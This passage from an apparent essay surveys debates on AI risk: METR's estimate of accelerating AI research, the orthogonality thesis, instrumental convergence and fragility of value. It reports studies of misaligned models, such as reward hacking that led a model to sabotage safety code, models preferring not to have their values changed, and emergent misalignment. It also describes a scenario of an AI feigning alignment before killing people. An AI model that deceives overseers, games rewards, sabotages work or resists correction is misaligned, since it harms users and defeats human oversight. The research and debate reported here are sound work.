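The most direct evidence about the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, staffing and computing power. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

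Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

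METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. He also warns that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Readers can't check all the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

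The 80% is the least reliable of these numbers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computers to test their ideas, separate from those it uses for training. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling research labour, human or AI, speeds up progress by only about 46% (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46), while doubling computing power as well gives the full factor of two. Once he allows for the extra computers, AI's share of the acceleration is still large but falls below half.

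METR's finding supports the direction of Williams's first claim. It is harder to tell whether the process will keep accelerating itself. If AI doubles the pace of research and the pace then stays there, ten years of progress takes five. An explosion requires each gain to shorten the time to the next. For example, if the first step takes a year and each later step takes half as long as the one before, even an endless series of steps takes only two years.

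Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, states the same condition in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz also thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive reading. He expects it to go badly, though he allows that bottlenecks might still appear. The evidence covers one year at one company, and Thorstad warns against extending such local evidence very far.

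### Kurzweil's curve and Yudkowsky's loop

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky agree that progress feeds on itself, but Kurzweil means technology as a whole, including AI, while Yudkowsky means AI alone. METR's finding is about AI models, so it is evidence for Yudkowsky's feedback loop. We can infer little from it about the rest of technology, and a sudden doubling of pace fits Kurzweil's smooth curve rather poorly.

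If all technologies advance together, as Kurzweil expects, brain interfaces, medicine and defences against dangerous machines have a chance of keeping up with AI. If AI pulls ahead, as Yudkowsky expects, it may become superintelligent while everything people might use to control it or join with it is still primitive. So although both men accept that progress accelerates, Kurzweil's case for a good outcome is weaker if Yudkowsky's version is right.

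*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5 times a year, while the computing power needed to run a model of given ability falls about tenfold. Together these allow the number of AI "researchers" to grow 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows about 4%. If AI and humans each supplied one unit of research effort at the start of a year, humans would supply 1.04 units by the end and AI would supply 25, so total effort would have grown about thirteenfold.

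On this account, AI progress spills over into other fields and fits a century of technological change into a decade. Hassabis has predicted the same compression, describing AGI as ten times as big as the industrial revolution and ten times as fast. But the paper forecasts that mathematics, computer science and computational biology will speed up much more than particle physics or drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. If that is right, technologies will advance at different rates, and Kurzweil's hope that people can keep pace by merging with AI needs a separate argument that brain interfaces will develop quickly enough.

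### Intelligence as power

Both camps also expect greater intelligence to bring greater power over the world. Hassabis's plan for DeepMind has always been to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Bensinger and colleagues expect superintelligence to surpass people in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones".

In their 2012 dialogue, Goertzel defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", and Muehlhauser preferred "efficient cross-domain optimization". Both make the premise almost true by definition, because a more intelligent system is one that is better at getting what it aims for. The open questions are whether a single general ability of this kind exists and how much it can accomplish without time, materials and other people's cooperation.

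*AI 2027* shows how much the two camps' forecasts overlap. In the ending Pinker describes, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases, ends poverty and brings unprecedented stability, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. An optimist could have forecast the same benefits, and the abilities that produce them also make the killing possible.

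Pinker rejects this picture of intelligence and belongs with the forecast sceptics. He and Alexander argued about AI in 2022, and on 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged him on X to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, arguing that such debates reward clever put-downs and are a poor way to find the truth. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", including the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips.

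In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) quotes and then answers Pinker's main objection, which is that pessimists treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that they can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, to clever ones, and finally to an all-knowing machine. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment, however clever it is.

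Alexander replies that he needs only the ordinary sense of the word. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent still, and at some point they will pass humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually but sees no compelling reason to expect this just below human level. He also argues that abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found a similar pattern in rats, primates and birds. AI models that are better at translation are also better at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills.

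Alexander also holds Pinker's past predictions against him. In 2022 they argued about whether larger models would solve simple problems that GPT-3 got wrong, such as counting trophies on a table. Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could solve such problems, and an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander's argument is much stronger than Pinker's on whether AI can become more capable across the board. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss, because a system could beat every human on every test and still have to wait months for the results of a drug trial. Michael Anissimov replied to Kevin Kelly that a better mind could run many experiments in parallel, but this would only reduce the delay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that experiments will hold back some fields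 and still predicts a century of progress in a decade. Pinker's objection is therefore about how quickly an AI could gain power and how much it could gain. It weakens both camps' forecasts, since slow experiments would delay cures for disease as well as new weapons.

People would probably give laboratories, money and volunteers to an AI that cures diseases, but an AI trying to take over would have to get what it needs by force or deception, as the one in *AI 2027* does by appearing to be aligned. An optimist could therefore believe that AI will be powerful enough to transform medicine but not to defeat humanity. Goertzel does not hold this view, because he agrees that a superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Pinker's idea that an AI might be brilliant at some problems and poor at others would support it, but only if the AI lacked the abilities that would make it dangerous. For example,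 an AI that was hopeless at strategy but superb at biology could still design a pathogen.

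## Does greater intelligence bring better goals?

Whether a superintelligence cured diseases or released a pathogen would depend on its goals. Some people hope that intelligence itself will lead to good goals, because a mind able to remake the world would also see what is worth doing with it. Pessimists reply with the orthogonality thesis, but both sides use that name for claims of very different strength.

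### What the thesis states

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom thinks nearly any such goal could in principle be combined with nearly any level of intelligence. His examples include an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

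Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which leaves out wisdom and good sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never minds pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Bostrom takes no position on whether this preference is irrational, because the man could still be superb at planning.

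Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the orthogonality thesis is literally false. An agent that wanted to be much less intelligent would not stay highly intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal took five planets' worth of material to describe could not function. Armstrong therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not impossibly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

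His main argument is that anyone who denies this must also accept other strong claims. If no superintelligence could have the goal of making paperclips, a human society that badly wanted to design one would have to fail, even with a million years and vast resources. Nobody could build an "oracle" either, meaning a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions, because anyone who had one could connect it to a simpler machine that always took the action the oracle expected to yield the most paperclips. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips.

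Armstrong admits that his arguments do not prove the thesis for machines people could actually build, though he thinks they make it more likely. He thinks the thesis matters to AI designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. A note to the online version of *General purpose intelligence* informally describes the view he opposes as the instinct that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality and everything will be fine".

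### Possible, easy or likely

People use the word "orthogonality" for at least three claims:

- Possibility: a superintelligence with terrible goals could exist.
- Ease: such a machine would be no harder to build than a friendly one.
- Likelihood: the training that developers actually use will probably produce one.

Bostrom and Armstrong argue mostly that a superintelligence could have almost any goal. In a footnote, Bostrom warns that this does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. But he suggests that a machine that values only calculating the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare, because its goal is much simpler.

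Defenders of the ease claim sometimes imagine aliens who pay people a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, so a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake should not need a stranger or more complicated mind. This thought experiment is a good reason to think that a silly goal need not make an agent worse at planning, but it is much weaker evidence about how hard it is to put a chosen goal into a machine.

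The likelihood claim needs evidence about developers and their methods. Counting possible minds can't settle it because, as Goertzel pointed out in 2025, nobody will build AGI by picking a mind at random. Nor is it enough that developers mean well, since they may still fail to build what they intend.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses AI-risk writers of defending the possibility claim and then relying on a stronger claim about which motives to expect. The complaint is fair when someone answers "but people will build it to be kind" by citing orthogonality, but it does not apply to everyone. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung defends Bostrom's thesis but says the risk of catastrophe is significant only if we also assume that superintelligence is likely to exist and that giving it harmless goals is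 very difficult. He calls both assumptions strong.

The possibility claim still matters, because without it nobody would need to worry about alignment. But an optimist such as Goertzel can accept it, so optimists and pessimists disagree about how likely that possibility is.

### How indifference becomes dangerous

A superintelligence would not have to hate people in order to harm them, because of the convergent instrumental goals on MIRI's list. Bostrom, whose name for the idea is instrumental convergence, discusses five:

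- Staying in existence, since an agent that no longer exists usually can't advance its goal.
- Keeping its final goals unchanged, since a future self with different goals would stop working towards the present ones.
- Becoming more intelligent.
- Improving technology.
- Acquiring resources.

The machine whose only goal is to calculate pi could gain by destroying humanity, because people use matter and energy that it could turn into computers, and they might switch it off or give it another goal. While people are strong enough to stop it, the machine gets the most digits by cooperating with them. Once it expects more digits from destroying humanity, Bostrom writes, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". Good conduct under supervision is therefore weak evidence about the final goal of a system this capable, which also undermines Kurzweil's market test.

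Modest goals are less of a safeguard than they seem. Bostrom imagines an AI that has the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips and tries to maximise its chance of success. After making them, it could use extra resources to count them again, then to check the count, then to check the instruments. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the AI has no reason to stop if it has no other goals and checking sacrifices nothing it values.

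Bostrom adds that the argument is strongest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals and with technology that makes expansion easy. He says nobody fully understands how several superintelligences would treat one another. An agent can even have reasons to change its final goals, for example if others can inspect them and will trade only with an agent that values keeping its promises.

Instrumental convergence enlarges the set of goals that count as bad. If indifference to humans is enough to cause disaster, developers have to make a superintelligence care about humans, not just avoid making it malicious. We cannot infer from instrumental convergence how many AIs will have bad goals, since a machine that cared deeply about people would also seek resources and would use them to help people.

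### Could an AI reason its way to morality?

Immanuel Kant held that more rational beings have better insight into what is right and are better motivated to do it. David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. David Chalmers applied this dispute to superintelligence in a 2010 paper on the singularity. If Kant is right, a superintelligence might be better than people morally as well as intellectually, whereas on Hume's view we can't infer its desires from its intelligence.

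Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, leave that dispute open and argue that the case for existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that superintelligence would escape human control concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. The premise that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal an agent already has. Each premise may be true in its own sense, but an argument that switches between the two senses is invalid.

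Müller and Cannon's example is a vastly improved Go program. A program that considers only moves on the board is no threat, however well it plays. To become a threat, it must look beyond the game and realise that it could bribe its opponent, or that it would win more often if everyone else were dead. But a machine that can think that broadly should also be able to notice that some things matter more than winning at Go. Pessimists assume that it will have the first kind of thought but never the second, a line that Müller and Cannon say "seems to be arbitrary".

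The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Suppose that an AI whose final goal is to make paperclips evaluates whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips, and switching would mean fewer of them, so it keeps its goal. If it switched because of some deeper standard, making paperclips was never its final goal.

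Häggström also answers the charge of arbitrariness. He argues that the AI can consider any thought a human can, but that intelligence includes rejecting false ones. A cleverer agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, if "bad" just means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad when it leaves the number of wins unchanged, and a superintelligent Go player will see that.

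This reply works well against the claim that reflection must improve an agent's goals. But, as Häggström admits, it assumes the AI has a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what his opponents doubt. It also assumes that "better" has no meaning independent of the agent's goals. He therefore argues that a superintelligence would become moral by thinking only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

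Dung uses a 2020 survey to give some idea of how contentious it is to assume both moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. Among specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65% accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung expects realists to be less likely than others to be internalists, so the true share is probably lower.

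Dung also argues that internalism would not help much. Most internalists accept that a professor of ethics could talk brilliantly about right and wrong but feel no pull to do right. They deny only that the professor is sincerely making moral judgements. A superintelligence could likewise say that killing is wrong and go on killing, and a strong internalist would conclude only that it had not meant what it said.

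Even the full Tall Order would not guarantee that humans survive. If the true morality required maximising pleasure, a perfectly moral machine might replace human brains with matter that feels more pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom once considered a compromise in which nearly all of the accessible universe is turned into such matter and humans keep the Milky Way.

Häggström also describes a middle case, which he credits to Armstrong. Reflection might push AIs towards several stable goals, far fewer than all the possible ones. Developers would then have to start an AI close enough to a good goal to settle on it. Häggström remains sceptical of the Tall Order, but he puts the risk of an AI-related existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at only around 10%, so someone can accept orthogonality without expecting catastrophe.

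### Mickey Mouse and the will-to-think

Goertzel objects to orthogonality on different grounds. In his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, he pointed out that an AI could count as highly intelligent under his own definition while trying to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He found it useful to separate goals from methods and did so in his own AGI work. But he felt that the Mickey Mouse goal was stupid and "somehow out of harmony with the Cosmos", and he wanted a richer idea of intelligence that would explain why.

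Muehlhauser replied that the goal is stupid only when judged by Goertzel's own goals. If an agent values Mickey Mouse images above everything else, making them is the intelligent thing to do. He added that both men had defined intelligence as skill at achieving goals, so "stupid" here could not mean the opposite of "intelligent".

Muehlhauser is right about the definitions. If Goertzel redefined intelligence to exclude Mickey Mouse maximisers, such a machine would be just as powerful. Goertzel's intuition matters to the outcome only if it becomes a prediction that capable machines will abandon such goals, and he has not managed to convince himself of that.

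The philosopher Nick Land does make that prediction. In blog posts from the 2010s, he argued that the drives Bostrom treats as means, such as acquiring resources and becoming more intelligent, are the only real purposes. Malcolm Pollack (2017), in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes his main premise: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." Hypertrophy is overgrowth, so Land means that people now value for their own sake things that began as aids to survival.

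In his post "Will-to-Think", Land rewrites a thought experiment that pessimists use to explain why agents protect their goals. In the usual version, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to murder people, because he can foresee the murders. Land's pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land calls the desire to take it anyway the will-to-think, and believes minds with this desire will outcompete those that refuse. But Gandhi has more options than Land suggests, such as looking for a safer pill or spending longer working out which of his values he wants to keep.

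*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), by lumpenspace, gives the competitive argument in more detail. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but argues that training, competition and self-modification are unlikely to produce one. As such a machine learned deeper physics, it would have to keep relating its new picture of the world to the everyday idea of a paperclip. It would also have to resist changes that would make it more adaptable. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would have neither handicap.

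Nobody knows how large that penalty is. A machine that wants paperclips can do science as a means to that end, and translating one simple concept may take almost no effort. Competition also stops mattering if one AI gets far enough ahead to suppress all the others. The essay acknowledges that this possibility is the central issue and argues that holding on to power would itself require constant thought, but that thought need not change what the machine wants the power for.

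An argument against orthogonality, even a correct one, supports optimism only if it predicts goals that people would want. Land rejects orthogonality and expects superintelligence to pursue ever more intelligence and leave humans behind, which most optimists would not find reassuring, and lumpenspace does not think peaceful coexistence is likely either. Land welcomes this future because of what he values. Pollack sides with humans ("I'm with the monkeys") while thinking that Land may be right about the facts.

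### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky once held the belief that Armstrong set out to refute. In *Staring into the Singularity*, which he first wrote in 1996 as a teenager, he argued that humanity's only responsibility was to produce something smarter than itself, and that any other problems were for that smarter mind to solve.

He described his mistake in a series of blog posts in 2008. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalled that in 1997 he had expected any superintelligence to do what was right automatically, and to understand what that was better than people could. He had also considered that if life had no meaning, a superintelligence might find nothing worth doing. He reasoned that plans should assume life has meaning, because otherwise it makes no difference what anyone plans.

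Yudkowsky gave up the belief in stages. Around 2000, he began thinking about how to give an AI a morality, at first only as a fallback in case there was no objective one for it to find. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, another of the 2008 posts, describes how he conceded as little as possible each time he noticed a problem. Over the next few years, he came to think of an AI as a process that steers the world towards some outcomes and away from others, with nothing in the process itself to make those outcomes good.

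He expected an intelligence explosion throughout this time. When he believed that greater intelligence brings better goals, this was a reason to hurry, since every day of delay postponed a wiser mind. Once he gave up that belief, he saw building superintelligence quickly as the most dangerous thing anyone could do. His case is about as close as a real one comes to changing one premise while holding the others fixed.

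Yudkowsky gave up the belief that intelligence guarantees good goals, but that change alone would only have left him unsure what goals an AI will have, and he became much more pessimistic than that. He also came to believe that human values are complex and that most attempts to specify them would fail. Goertzel shares his doubts about the guarantee but rejects those further beliefs, which helps explain why the two men ended up in different camps.

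### What trained models show

The likelihood claim, unlike the possibility claim, depends on what training does. Dung points to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize reward under a rule set by its developers. He argues that training can produce a system that is excellent at earning reward under almost any such rule. Some game-playing AIs have learned to move in circles collecting points while ignoring the game their developers wanted them to play. Narrow systems like these can clearly be skilled without having sensible aims. Dung leaves open whether such a wide range of rules could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

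Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before any reinforcement learning, which might give them more human values. Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models have consistent values and whether those values depend on how capable the model is. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, showed models two at a time and asked which they preferred. They then gave each outcome an average score μ and a spread σ that best fitted the model's choices:

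probability of choosing A over B = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If A scores one point higher than B and both have a σ² of 0.5, the model should choose A about 84% of the time.

Larger models made more consistent choices, and their scores were also more alike. This is evidence against the claim that intelligence and goals "freely vary" in the models companies actually train, but not against the claim that they could. The most likely cause is that companies train on much the same text and use similar methods afterwards, so the convergence may result more from the training text than from greater intelligence.

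The models converged on values that were not reliably good. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also had stronger preferences against having their values changed, as Bostrom's argument about preserving goals would predict. These results come from forced choices between hypothetical outcomes, which leave a model little room to show indifference, and they may be a poor guide to how it would act.

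In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues found that a small amount of extra training could make a model's values much worse. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

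Models trained on secure code stayed well behaved, and so did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class. The insecure code alone therefore did not cause the bad behavior. The model that misbehaved seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant secretly harming the person it was meant to help.

Other researchers soon reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Betley and colleagues, in the work *Nature* published in January 2026, found rates as high as 50% in some models.

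These experiments bear most directly on how easily a capable model can acquire bad goals. A few thousand examples turned a helpful model hostile, but it could still hold a conversation, so its abilities did not depend on its good behaviour. The experiments are weaker evidence about how likely this is to happen, because developers do not normally train their products to sabotage users. They also give optimists some encouragement. The bad traits appeared together, as they might in a human villain, which suggests that a model's values come in recognisably human combinations rather than varying independently. Researchers at OpenAI also found that a few hundred good examples were enough to realign a misaligned model.

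An experiment at Anthropic more closely resembled ordinary AI development. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

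They then repeated the training and told the model, in one line of its instructions, that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated just as much, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. Pessimists can point out that an ordinary flaw in training caused serious misalignment, and optimists can respond that one sentence removed most of it. However, the researchers could already see and measure this model's bad behaviour.

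## Does a small error in an AI's values ruin the outcome?

Developers could avoid every failure in those experiments and still build an AI whose values differ slightly from the ones they intended. Most optimists think that would be good enough, while pessimists think it could be ruinous in a superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* summarizes the standard argument for AI risk, which includes the fragility of value as one reason to expect superhuman AI to want outcomes about as bad for people as an empty universe.

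### Complexity and fragility

The complexity and the fragility of value are separate claims, though pessimists often mention them together. Something is complex if it takes a long description, and fragile if a small error in that description ruins it. A novel runs to hundreds of thousands of characters, yet it survives a misprint. A ten-digit phone number is far simpler but more fragile, because one wrong digit connects the caller to a stranger.

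The pessimist argument depends on human values being both complex and fragile. If they were complex but robust, developers would make many small mistakes, but most would do little harm. If they were simple, developers could write them down and check them, even if they were fragile.

Yudkowsky's comparison with a phone number illustrates what fragility would mean but gives no evidence that human values are fragile. His essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) tries to supply that evidence by removing one value at a time from an otherwise complete set. Besides the loss of boredom, he imagines a mind that does not care whether its feelings match reality. It enjoys the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend without ever doing either. Another mind places no value on conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but no one consciously enjoys them, though Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know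 whether such a mind is possible. He thinks several different omissions would be this bad, but not all of them.

One objection is that any intelligent agent needs something like boredom, because an agent that never tries anything new will miss better ways to reach its goal. Yudkowsky replies that finding those better ways requires only limited exploration. Someone who wants the best dinner in town every night might try fifty restaurants, pick a favourite and eat there for the rest of their life. People also want novelty for its own sake, which he regards as an accident of human evolution that most possible minds would not share.

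Yudkowsky writes that he would welcome a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he could never understand. But he thinks that such a civilisation will arise only if whatever shapes the future values variety and experience, and that those preferences now exist only in human brains.

### Adding and multiplying

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a good future has four components (pleasure, variety, freedom and contact with reality), each scored from 0 to 1. The overall value could be the average of the four scores, which is a way of adding them, or their product.

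| Future | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All four at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three at 1, variety at 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| All four at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 |

Losing variety removes a quarter of the value if the components add, and all of it if they multiply. Multiplication also makes it more dangerous for value to have many components, because small errors compound. With twenty components at 0.9 each, the average is 0.9 but the product is only 0.12.

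Yudkowsky's claim that some losses are fatal and others are not fits a mixture of the two, such as:

value = consciousness × variety × (music + friendship + sport) ÷ 3

In this formula, a future loses a third of its value without sport and all of it without consciousness. People can agree that a formula like this is roughly right and still disagree about which components belong outside the brackets. Someone who would be content to have the same experiences repeat forever, for example, would move variety inside the brackets.

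Adding components is not always safe either, because one that falls far below zero, as suffering might, can outweigh all the others. For example, scores of 1, 1, 1 and −10 average −1.75.

### How hard the AI optimises

The damage also depends on how far the AI can go in pursuing its slightly wrong goal. Suppose it divides 100 units of resources among the four components, each component's score is the number of units it gets, and the value to humans is the product of the scores. The best division is 25 each. An AI that cares about everything except variety will move units from variety to the other three. If it can move only five units, variety keeps 20, the others get about 26.7 each, and humans still have 97% of the best possible value. If the same AI can move all 25, the value to humans is zero.

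Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study this effect mathematically. One of their examples is an agent that controls two railway switches. Humans give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to making one of them turn, and 0 to making both turn, which causes a crash. The agent agrees about the first three outcomes but gives the crash a value of 1. One way to model its influence is:

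chance of outcome x = p(x)e^(k·g(x)) ÷ Σ p(y)e^(k·g(y))

Here p is the chance of an outcome before the agent acts, g is the value the agent gives it, and k is the agent's optimising power. The sum covers all the outcomes. If all four start out equally likely, the formula gives these results:

| Optimising power (k) | Chance of a crash | Average value to humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
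| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

At low power, the agent is hardly worse than chance. At high power, its single mistake decides almost everything.

Cross and colleagues call an agent's values catastrophic if human value falls to its minimum as optimising power grows without limit, whatever the starting chances and the agent's method. They then ask how accurate training must be to rule such values out. In a world with finitely many outcomes, none of which humans consider perfect, being wrong about a single outcome can make the agent's values catastrophic. Perfect outcomes provide some protection. With ten of them, the agent would usually have to be wrong about at least eleven outcomes. In a continuous world, catastrophic values remain possible however rarely the agent disagrees with humans. The proof uses an agent that shares human values except that it assigns a very high value to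 a tiny region around the worst possible outcome. A powerful optimiser will seek out that region, even though random checks will almost never find it.

An agent can also care about all the right things but weigh them wrongly. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal account of the same research, describes an AI that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. The AI might give satisfaction so little weight that it sacrifices all of it to serve more meals. GPT-4o's unequal valuation of American and Japanese lives is the same kind of error. How much harm such an error could do again depends on how the components combine. In the example with 100 units, the AI might put all of them into pleasure, which leaves the sum unchanged but reduces the product to zero.

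These results show that catastrophic errors can exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them. The thin spike in the informal account is unnatural, as its author concedes. The author considered estimating how likely such errors are by assuming that simpler values are more likely, but found that the choice of simplicity measure can make the answer as large or as small as one likes.

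A good outcome isn't necessarily hard to reach just because few sets of AI values would produce it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Engineers could also learn from crashes, so the comparison is reassuring only if AI developers can correct their mistakes too.

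*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) separates the claim that pursuing virtually any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction from a second claim, which would state how much optimisation that takes. The paper takes no position on whether the first claim is true, and someone who accepts it could still think that no AI will come close to that extreme. Cross and colleagues suggest designing AI to stay well short of it. A "quantilizer", for example, picks at random from the 10% of options it ranks highest. If one option in a thousand is a disaster that looks like the best choice, an AI that always takes the top option will pick it every time, while the quantilizer will pick it 1% of the time.

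### Learning values from people

Human values have changed and survived, as Goertzel points out, and this is good evidence that they can withstand the differences found among humans. But people in every period got bored, felt pain and cared whether their friends were real, so history has not tested what happens when values like these are missing, which is what worries Yudkowsky. No past society could rebuild the whole world to suit its values. The historical record therefore covers only small errors and weak optimisation, and even a pessimist would expect little damage from that combination.

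He has a better reply to the argument from complexity. In the 2010 essay on the IEET site, he calls human value "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting", and says people know it mainly through practice, empathy and memories of particular events. He therefore expects an AI to learn it best by interacting with people, though he accepts that this isn't guaranteed to work. Developers now do something similar when they have people rank a model's answers and train the model to give answers more like the preferred ones.

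Matthew Barnett, one of the three entrepreneurs who later complained that there was no standard argument to answer, thought the success of such training should make MIRI more hopeful. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he discusses what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is to build a function that rates how good any outcome is. An AI that only understood human values would not solve this, because it might lie or stay silent. But GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant, not what they literally said. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's.

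Barnett supported his reading of MIRI with a 2017 talk by Soares. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. He also distinguished between giving an AI the right objective and getting it to pursue that objective. Barnett concluded that MIRI had expected both to be hard and that the first was turning out to be easier, though he agreed that the second remained unsolved.

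Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. In his view, complexity matters because getting anything into an AI's preferences is difficult and unreliable, and this is harder when the goal is complicated. Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of believing that AI would fail to understand people, and that he had said so at the top of his post.

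One commenter summarised Barnett's position as saying that a very short instruction, "call GPT and ask it what's good", now points to roughly human values. Another objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. Others thought the comparison unfair because a language model, unlike a stranger on the phone, can be part of the AI itself and share all its information.

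Barnett makes the stronger case about complexity. If a model already contains a good approximation of human judgement, developers need far less information to point an AI towards it. His case against fragility is weaker. He considers it unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgement, and he may well be right for ordinary decisions. But suppose a model scores outcomes as well as a sensible person would, except that it wrongly gives one in a million a very high score. Someone asking it everyday questions would probably never notice. An AI that searched a billion outcomes for the highest score would find about a thousand of these errors and could choose one of them.

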